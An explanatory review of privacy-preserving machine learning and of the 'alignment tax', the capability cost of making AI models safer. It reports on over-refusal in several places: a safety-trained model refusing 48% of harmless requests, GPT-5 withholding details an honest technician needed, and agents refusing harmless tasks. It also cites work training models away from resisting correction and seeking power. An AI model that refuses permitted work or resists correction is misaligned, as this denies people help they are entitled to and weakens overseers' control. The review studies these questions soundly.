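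Some of the efficiency gains come from protecting less information. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a drug interacts with a protein while sending about 950 times less data. Better cryptography reduced the data from 481 to 41.5 megabytes per prediction, a factor of about 12. The remaining factor of about 82 came from keeping only the drug secret, rather than the protein and the model as well, and from designing a model to suit that arrangement. This second reduction is useful if the protein and the model are public anyway, but it isn't available to a company that wants to hide its model.

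Secure hardware slows models much less than encryption does. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it reduced the throughput of language models on H100 chips by 4–8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss on newer chips of about 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so independent tests would be useful. The user no longer has to trust the server's operator, but she has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a way to break into the hardware. Encryption relies on mathematical assumptions instead, but it makes large models slower and requires more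 communication. Neither approach stops a model from reproducing a training record that it has memorized.

### Keeping data on the device

A phone company that wants to improve its keyboard could collect everyone's messages. With *federated learning*, it sends the current model to the phones instead. Each phone trains the model on its owner's messages and returns an *update*, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The company averages the updates and sends out the new model. It no longer needs a central store of messages, which a thief could steal by breaking into its servers.

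But an update depends on the data that produced it. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model that multiplies a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and adds a constant. In standard training, each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error times the patient's age or blood pressure, and the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. If the patient is 71 with a blood pressure of 150 and the error is 0.2, the changes are in the proportions 14.2, 30 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives the patient's exact age and blood pressure.

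Updates from a large neural network, averaged over many records, are much harder to decode. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers moved from reconstructing single records to attacking large batches, repeated rounds of training and text. Still, *SPEAR++* (2025) says it is poorly understood when these attacks are a realistic threat. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested image models under increasingly realistic conditions. They concluded that an attacker probably couldn't reconstruct images from modern models designed for performance, even when an update came from a single image. This is reassuring for many uses, but they studied one family of attacks, didn't test text, and assumed a server that follows the rules, which excludes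 a company that tampers with the model it sends out.

The company needs only the sum of the updates, so the phones can combine them using random shares, as the hospitals did, without revealing any one person's update to the company. The finished model may still reveal something about the messages. Adding noise limits this but, as usual, makes the model less accurate. Federated learning removes the need to collect raw data in one place and reduces the risk of a large theft. It also moves training to people's phones, which limits the size of the model.

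### Publishing invented records

A hospital that wants to share its records with outside researchers can train a program on them and publish the *synthetic data* it generates, which are rows of invented patients with similar statistical patterns. These data can still reveal information about real patients, though vendors often describe them as anonymous because no row belongs to a real person. Suppose only one patient had a $2 million bill. If enormous bills appear in the synthetic data only when the program has learned from her record, their presence reveals that her record was used.

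Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured this risk using records from Texas hospitals and an American census dataset. They trained generators on samples of 1,000 records, with and without a chosen person, and had an attacker guess from the synthetic data whether that person's record was in the sample. Scores ranged from 0, where the synthetic data protected the person no better than the real records, to 1, where the attacker learned nothing. With generators that lacked differential privacy, randomly chosen people scored close to 1. But under one attack, four of the five unusual hospital patients averaged below 0.8, and one scored almost 0 with one of the generators.

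They then compared synthetic data with an older procedure from England's National Health Service. The procedure merges rare categories, deletes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers, and ensures that several people (ten in this test) share each combination of certain traits. They trained models on each version of the hospital data to predict a patient's risk of dying.

| Training data | Accuracy |
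|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% |
| Older anonymization | 70.5% |
| Synthetic data without differential privacy | 68.0% |
| Synthetic data with an ε of 10 | 62.0% |

The older procedure protected two of the five unusual patients well, because it was likely to delete their rows, but left the other three exposed. Synthetic data protected those three better, but protected one of the first two less well. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data doesn't offer a better tradeoff than older methods, and that hospitals can't easily predict which patients it will protect.

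They also found a leak in two generators that were supposed to be differentially private. The software needed the range of each column, such as the smallest and largest hospital bill, and read it directly from the patients' records. This could undo the protection that ε was supposed to guarantee, without changing ε. When the researchers supplied ranges from other sources, the protection mostly matched the guarantee, but the synthetic data became much less accurate.

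Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in a reply also called *Synthetic Data*, argued that the test was too easy for the attacker. The samples without the chosen patient contained no other patients with extreme bills, so the attacker only had to check whether a sample contained an extreme bill. When they put a different extreme patient in those samples, the attacker raised many more false alarms. They also objected that the original team had capped extreme values before anonymizing the records but not before generating synthetic data. With the same capping for both, synthetic data achieved a better tradeoff than anonymization.

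Both criticisms are fair, and the second weakens the claim that synthetic data is no better. But the original test still measures the risk to a patient who really is the only one with such a bill, and capping removes the extreme values that someone studying rare cases or fraud may need. Sarmin and colleagues also blame the apparent failure of differential privacy on the unusual samples, which is less convincing because the guarantee should hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual.

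Later work gives hospitals more reason to be careful about claims that synthetic data has passed a privacy test. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks on data from nine generators and 57 datasets, and found that no attack was consistently best. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) reviewed seven commercial tools and found only one that both stated its ε and included an audit. Another offered security certificates, which cover how a company handles data but not what its synthetic data reveals. At ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, few of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or a test attack.

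A developer who needs realistic records only to test software can make them up without using any real ones, so there is no conflict. For research on common conditions, synthetic data can ease the conflict. The remaining risk falls mostly on unusual patients. If the synthetic data hides those patients well, researchers who study rare diseases lose the information they need.

### Whose data is public?

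Private training appears to reduce accuracy far less when the model has first learned from public data, a step called *public pretraining*. Without it, the best differentially private model that Tramèr and colleagues cite recognized 39.4% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, with an ε of 8. Another model, pretrained on four billion images from the web, reached 86.8% with a stricter ε of 1, which is about the accuracy of the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

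But ε covers only the data used in the private stage. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as private. When Peter W., a real person, types his name, the model completes it with his phone number, which he had once included in a report to the government. The company can truthfully say it kept its promise, since his number wasn't in the data it had agreed to protect. The conflict between privacy and accuracy is much smaller for the customers, but the company has only defined it away for Peter W. by calling his data public.

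Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on personal information can do harm even if the information is already online, because a model can spread it far beyond the setting in which someone shared it, and some people never chose to publish it at all. GPT-2's training data included a log of private conversations that the participants probably didn't know was online. Google's *VaultGemma* report also warns that calling a model private because its fine-tuning was private can create a false sense of security. A company could avoid the problem by pretraining only on data whose owners had agreed to that use, or by making pretraining private too, as Google did with VaultGemma.

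Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy figures show much about how well the method works on sensitive data. In one common test, developers pretrain a model on ImageNet and then privately train it to recognize ten kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes, that ImageNet already contains. Medical records may have much less in common with the web. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) addresses this concern with tests on three datasets that differed greatly from the public data. Pretraining turned private models from unusable to nearly as good as nonprivate ones. Another team got good results on chest X-rays but didn't test private training without pretraining, so its results don't show how much the public data helped.

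However, private fine-tuning sometimes makes models much less accurate. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) describes it as almost as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning for several well-known models, but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports large losses for two small ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
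|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Private (ε = 8) | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Ordinary | 90.7% | 59.9% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Private (ε = 8) | 83.9% | 37.7% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on the last task, so private fine-tuning taught VaultGemma very little about it.

Larger models tend to lose less accuracy, but most people can't run them on their own devices. Tramèr and colleagues point out that users may then have to send their messages to a company's servers to use a model that protects the people whose messages trained it. They doubted that secure hardware could handle models with billions of parameters. The recent tests on NVIDIA chips suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle, so a company could protect both groups if its users are willing to trust the hardware.

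## Does making a model safer make it less capable?

Private training made VaultGemma worse at answering questions, and training a model to be safe can similarly make it less capable. This loss is part of the alignment tax, the extra cost of aligning a system. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system. If alignment destroys all of a system's performance, people have to choose between an unaligned system and none. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can find methods that lower it.

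### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three burdens of alignment that a single figure would combine. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who rate answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

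Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to win it back. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on programming problems, but the score recovers if the model always writes two programs and keeps the better one. Each answer now takes twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%. If the model needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, it makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task on average, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts all four attempts as extra, including the one the model would have made anyway.)

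This expresses the loss in money, but it works only if more attempts help. A model with a 60% chance of solving any given problem on each try will solve 84% of them in two tries, but a model that always solves the same 60% gains nothing from more tries. Something also has to pick the better answer, which is easy for a program that can be run on test cases and much harder for medical advice.

The other two taxes, development cost and time, don't appear in a model's scores. Leike, who worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, roughly guessed that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of this cost doesn't depend on model size, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code.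 Leike warned that this speedup may not last, since developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

A high tax rate can still be affordable if it applies to a small cost. Leike imagines using AI systems to do the alignment research for each new model. If, without any tax, that research would cost 1% of the new model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

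### InstructGPT and other early models

OpenAI made InstructGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI then mixed some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text. This recovered most of the lost performance, but not all of it.

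The same training that lowered the model's scores on some standard tests made it much better at what most customers wanted. In human evaluations, people significantly preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given examples to imitate. Leike notes that this comparison leaves out any legitimate requests that a model refuses.

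Anthropic found that the alignment tax also depended on a model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a review by Canale (2026), reports that RLHF lowered the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved the results of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. Such trends are uncertain because most research on how alignment changes with size compares only two to five models from one family.

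Canale also ran a larger test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One part used multiple-choice questions about dispositions such as seeking power or resisting correction. Canale trained each model to give the risky answer at most 5% of the time while keeping its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within two points of its starting value. The computing power this took grew roughly as the 0.48th power of the model's size, so a model 144 times as large needed only about 11 times as much. The smallest model lost ability during correction and met this target or a similar one for truthfulness in only one of six runs. Among the larger models, however, the computing power needed rose faster with size, and by 72 billion parameters it may have been growing in proportion to size.

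### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model to reason and then trains it to be safe. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and adjusted all of its parameters in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They used two sets of examples: SafeChain, whose responses include long reasoning, and DirectRefusal, whose responses all have the same short thought followed by a refusal.

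| Model | Average score on three mathematics and science tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more reasoning ability than its reasoning training had added. Repeating the same short thought may have led it to reason less on every task.

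Results for two other reasoning models suggest that making a model safer does not by itself explain the loss of capability. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score on a set of difficult science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same examples lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was smaller because a closely related DeepSeek model had written the examples.

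Their measure of harm is also debatable. One question they class as harmful asks what the "f word" is in Spanish, and many people would consider a correct answer harmless.

Huang and colleagues write that the tradeoff seems unavoidable in the procedure they tested, where safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. Experiments with gentler training methods make that definition hard to defend.

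### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reused the DirectRefusal examples but restricted how training could change the model. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each table and adds a much simpler one to it. In the simplest version, called rank 1, training adjusts one column and one row of numbers, whose product fills the added table. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, that is 10,000 numbers to adjust instead of 25 million.

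Earlier research suggested that a few directions within a model largely control whether it refuses a request. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that ordinary safety training changes far more than those directions, and suspected that the unnecessary changes were damaging the model's reasoning. They tested three reasoning models with 7 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Adjusting all the parameters made the models safer but worse at reasoning, as Huang and colleagues had found. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe, and they reasoned almost as they had before. The 14-billion model became slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion model slightly worse at a mathematics test, while the 7-billion model improved.

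This is strong evidence that most of the loss came from the training method, because the examples were the same. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test the models against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. LoRA also didn't work well on a model without reasoning training. They theorize that LoRA works best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being protected is complex, because a complex ability can tolerate a few unneeded changes.

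*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the damage to reasoning also depends on the quality and consistency of the safety data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, so they resemble how it already reasons. This made the smallest Qwen3 model safer than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead rewrites existing safety examples to suit the model.

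A developer can reduce the capability lost to alignment even after training has finished. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended a model's parameters from before and after alignment. Some blends were more accurate than either original, so at least one of the originals did not have the best achievable trade-off between safety and capability.

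### Removing the harmful part of each update

A more direct approach is to check every update for damage before making it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call their version orthogonal gradient projection. A gradient, as in private training, is a list of how much to change each parameter. The method compares the gradient for safety with gradients for general abilities:

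1. Choose small sets of examples that represent abilities worth keeping. Sun and colleagues used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found that 100–200 examples in each were enough.
2. Calculate the gradient for each set. This gives the direction in which small changes to the parameters affect that ability most.
3. Adjust these directions so that they are perpendicular to each other and have a length of 1.
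4. Calculate the safety gradient from a batch of safety examples.
5. Measure how far the safety gradient points along each protected direction, and subtract that part.
6. Update the model with what remains. Every few updates, repeat steps 2 and 3, because the directions change as the model does.

If *g* is the safety gradient and *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the protected directions, the gradient used for the update is

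*g* − (*g* · *u*<sub>1</sub>)*u*<sub>1</sub> − (*g* · *u*<sub>2</sub>)*u*<sub>2</sub> − …

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and safety training would change them by (2, 1). Its general ability falls fastest when the parameters move in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The change has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 in that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the change leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component in that direction is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A small enough step along (0.8, −0.6) therefore leaves general ability the same.

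But the step also improves safety less. Its benefit is proportional to how far it moves in the direction of the original change, which falls from 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The developer has to train for longer or accept less safety. If the two directions overlap less, as they may in a model with billions of parameters, projection removes less of the benefit.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two ordinary chatbots, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using 10,000 safety examples. The table shows Qwen's scores after two rounds of safety training, the first on example answers and the second on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better in every row.

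| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With 10,000 general examples added | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Coping with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
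| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Projection recovered almost all of the model's lost ability to follow instructions and about half of its lost ability to handle misleading wording, without making it worse at refusing harmful requests. But projection did slightly worse on general knowledge than ordinary safety training did.

The paper's headline figure is the average percentage gain over the original model across ten tests. For Qwen, projection raised this figure from 34% to 43%. About six-sevenths of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, where a rise from 0.5 to 3.0 counts as a very large percentage change. Sun and colleagues sensibly advise readers to look at the individual tests.

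On Llama, projection eased the tradeoff without removing it. Ordinary safety training lowered the instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3, while with projection it was 57.7. But on WildChat, another safety test, Llama scored 45.8 with projection, compared with 59.4 after ordinary safety training. LoRA preserved Llama's abilities far less well, with an instruction-following score of 16.8. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's warning about models without reasoning training.

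The method protects only the abilities its examples represent. When Sun and colleagues used only the helpfulness examples in a shorter form of training, the model scored 1.9 on factual questions, compared with 3.2 when they used only the truthfulness examples. If a developer reports that the method preserves "general ability" without saying which abilities it protected, readers can't tell how the choice of examples affected the result. Projection also lengthened one round of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it replaced part of the loss in performance with extra development time. Mixing in general examples took over four hours.

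Other researchers have applied projection to reinforcement learning, including Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *SAVeR²*, training reasoning models with up to 671 billion parameters. They adjust the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, which keeps any part that would help both. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the shared part whether or not the gradients conflict.

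The *SAVeR²* abstract describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The average score on five general tests rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.5 for one with 14 billion, but fell by 0.7 for one with 7 billion. These changes are small, since one of the tests has only 30 problems and one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points. But on another of the five, a programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores also match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests in tests of over-refusal, up from 5% before safety training.

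### When the path curves

Projection relies on a *first-order* approximation, which treats the effect of each parameter as constant over a small step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this kind of protection fails as training continues. They study the reverse problem of training a safe model for a harmless task, such as solving mathematics problems, without making it unsafe. The geometry is similar, but safety is the ability being protected.

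One paper assumes that safety depends heavily on a few directions in the model's parameter space, and that the new task's gradient at first points almost entirely away from them. The gradient changes as training updates the parameters, so a developer who checked only the start of training would conclude too early that safety was not at risk.

Suppose parameter *x* has to increase for the new task, and parameter *y* has to stay at 0 for the model to be safe. Training lowers the loss −*x* − *cxy*, where *c* > 0 measures how strongly the two parameters interact.

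1. At the start, *x* and *y* are both 0. Changing *y* alone has no effect on the loss, so training only increases *x*.
2. After a short time *t*, *x* is about *t*. Increasing *y* now lowers the loss at a rate of *ct*, so training increases *y* as well.
3. This push grows steadily, so *y* reaches about *ct*²/2.
4. If the damage to safety is proportional to *y*², it is proportional to *t*⁴.

Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times as much damage, at least early on. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and suggest it explains why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

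The theorem describes training that nobody corrects along the way. In the example, removing the *y* part of every update would keep *y* at 0 however long training lasted. Repeated projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change, and Springer and colleagues say a defence would have to keep tracking them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this by recalculating their protected directions. One of their tests supports the warning about outdated directions and shows that updating them helps. The score on factual questions was 3.4 when they recalculated the directions every five updates and 1.5 when they never did, about the same as with no projection.

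Even with up-to-date directions, each step does a little damage because the approximation isn't exact. *OrthAlign* (2025), which describes another projection method, guarantees limited drift only while the curvature and the steps are small. The *SAVeR²* paper limits the total loss to an amount proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, other things being equal. Taking twice as many steps of half the size would halve this limit. A developer can therefore reduce the damage from curvature by using more computation, though the limit covers only the reasoning tasks used in training.

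The objection matters more once a model leaves its developer, because customers may fine-tune it without protecting its safety training. Springer and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 100 mathematics problems, and the average harmfulness of its answers, rated from 1 to 5 by another model, rose from 1.2 to about 3.5. Someone would then have to repeat the safety training, which might again reduce the model's capabilities.

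But their results don't show this always happens. A small Llama model scored 1.1 before training on the same problems, 1.4 after training that adjusted all its parameters, and 1.1 after training with LoRA. Springer and colleagues also didn't measure the curvature that their theorem depends on, because calculating it took too much computing power. They showed that safety depends on relatively few directions, and that most of the harmful training data changed the model more along those directions when they adjusted all the parameters. Neither result shows that curvature caused the damage.

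### Is any of the cost necessary?

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, reports that the relationship between a model's capability scores and the robustness of its safety is still poorly understood because organizations test safety in such different ways. The experiments on reasoning models do show that the loss of capability depends heavily on the training method. Huang and colleagues found a loss of 31 points with one method, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman nearly avoided such losses by using a different method with the same examples. But several of the best methods still caused some loss, and a small loss on a few tests doesn't rule out losses elsewhere.

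Some theories describe a loss of capability that no method can avoid, but only under certain conditions. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, defines the alignment tax rate by how much the direction for safety overlaps with the directions for capability inside a model, assuming the model represents both linearly. *The Geometry of Forgetting* gives a formula for the "unavoidable" loss on a new task when training has to preserve alignment, using an approximation that works for small changes.

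If safety training in the two-parameter model would change the parameters by exactly (0.6, 0.8), projection would remove the whole change. Any small step towards safety would reduce general ability, so the model would be on its frontier, at least for small changes. A developer might still do better by making a larger change, adding parameters or starting again with different data. The theorem about risk scores is much stronger, because it applies to every possible score when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. None of these studies proves a comparable result for safety and capability.

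A few conflicts between safety and capability follow from how we define the terms. If we count explaining how to make a nerve agent as a capability, a model that always refuses to do so is less capable. Most people would happily give up that capability, so calling the loss an alignment tax is misleading.

The harder cases are questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Suppose 999 students and one would-be attacker ask the same question about a virus, and the model can't tell them apart. It can help them all, refuse them all, or give them all a vaguer answer, but no training method can make it help only the students. The company could ease this conflict by checking who its users are, but the students would lose some privacy.

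## What do claims of costless alignment leave unmeasured?

When a model can't tell a student from an attacker, a vaguer answer may serve people better than full help or a refusal. OpenAI built this idea into GPT-5 in August 2025 and called it *safe completions*. The evidence suggests that it made the model safer and more helpful, but the published scores leave out some of the people the change made worse off.

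### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. An earlier model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A technician or a bomb-maker could have received either response, depending on how they worded the request.

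The new training gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and multiplies them. An answer can earn points for helpfulness by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. The scores in this table are invented:

| Answer to the fireworks question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
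| General guidance and advice on where to find the details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A model that can only comply or refuse has to choose between the first two rows. The third row adds another option, which is why safety and helpfulness can both improve. Multiplying the scores also means that a dangerous answer with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers add rewards together instead, a high score on one value can cancel a serious violation of another. But multiplication still lets the two values trade off in borderline cases. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn more than the third row does.

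Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them:

| | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
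| Controlled test: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On questions related to biological weapons, graders thought 14.7% of them risked moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In similar work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

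### The technician's missing answer

GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks technician any numbers. It told him to follow the safety standards and ask the manufacturer for the data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents this as an improvement over o3. It may well be one for the public, but an honest technician would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

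The automatic helpfulness score can't measure his loss, because it covers only answers that the grader judged safe. Suppose 100 technicians ask such questions. The old model gives 50 of them full details, which the grader calls unsafe, and refuses the other 50, which scores 1 out of 4, the minimum. Its reported average is therefore 1. The new model gives all 100 partial help worth 3, so reported helpfulness rises from 1 to 3. If the full answers had counted as 4, the old average would have been 2.5. Helpfulness would then have risen by only 0.5, and the 50 technicians who used to get full details would be worse off.

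The human comparisons avoid this problem because reviewers compared the two answers even when one was unsafe. Their preference for safe completions is therefore stronger evidence than the automatic score. However, the reviewers were judging answers to other people's questions and didn't need the information themselves, as someone preparing a fireworks display would.

OpenAI also changed its definition of harm. Under its old policy on illicit behaviour, models had to refuse anything resembling advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work. Some of the added helpfulness may therefore come from permitting more. This looks sensible, because reviewers who hadn't seen the policy still rated the new answers at least as safe. In the controlled test, though, the automatic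 grader found slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less severe.

Another option is to ask the technician whether he has a licence. Bao and colleagues argue that most tests score a single answer, which can make such a question look unhelpful. They wrote 91 prompts in which values conflict, people legitimately disagree, or important information is missing, and gave them to four models. The models recognized the difficulty and handled it well in only 13.7% of the 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. This was a small demonstration with prompts chosen to be hard, so it is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

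A score based on whether an agent refuses or complies doesn't measure how much power the agent used. An agent asked to tidy one folder might do so with a tool that can change the whole account, and the score would count this as a success. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, would enforce permissions outside the model, so that the agent can't reach anything it doesn't need. They call the alignment tax on agents "an artifact, not a price", because the usual score merges doing the task with resisting an attack. That goes too far, since users lose something real when an agent refuses a harmless task. But strict permissions could reduce the need to train agents to be suspicious, if somebody takes the time to set them correctly.

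### When one value moves others

A test of whether a model has become more cautious won't show whether it has also become less kind. Chen and Shen (2026) tried to measure such side effects in *Value Alignment Tax*. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, which divide into 56 narrower ones. A language model wrote two everyday scenes for each pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics, 264 scenes in all. For every scene and narrow value, it wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 29,568 items.

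Chen and Shen had four models judge actions on a five-point scale, before and after pushing each model towards or away from a value. They trained only one of the four, Qwen3-4B. They steered the others, and Qwen too in some tests, by putting two to eight examples in the prompt, so most of the results concern prompting rather than training. The measure works as follows:

1. For each item, calculate how much the model's score for each value changed.
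2. For each pair of values, calculate the rank correlation between their changes. This is 1 if the items where one value rose most are also those where the other rose most, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the changes are unrelated.
3. Square all the correlations between different values, add them up and take the square root. Dividing by the square root of ten, the number of values, gives the tax for the whole system.

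Similar gains could come with different taxes. Four examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on power by 0.11 with a tax of 0.09, while two examples raised GPT-4o-mini's by 0.12 with a tax of 0.14. Training Qwen on pairs of better and worse answers produced a gain of 0.120 and a tax of 0.126 partway through. By the end, the gain had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158, so stopping earlier would have been better on both measures. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most closely linked to the others.

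These links were weak, however. With ten values, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. The scenes may also have influenced the answers. People who checked a small sample of the scenes rated them 3 out of 5 on average for not favouring a particular action.

A bigger weakness is that the measure counts any linked change as a cost, whether or not anyone would object to it. Suppose a developer wants two models to care more about security and tests them on four scenes:

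| Change in score | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Correlation with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, both models | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | |
| Benevolence, first model | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Benevolence, second model | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The first model becomes more benevolent and gets the highest possible tax. The second becomes less benevolent in every scene and gets a tax of zero. Chen and Shen defend counting welcome changes on the grounds that any unplanned change means the developer has less control over the model. This is a reasonable concern, but "tax" is a misleading name for it. They also describe a simpler measure, the average change in each value divided by the gain in the target, which would reveal the second model's problem. A developer who reported both measures could ask people whether they minded the changes.

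### Variety, calibration and accuracy

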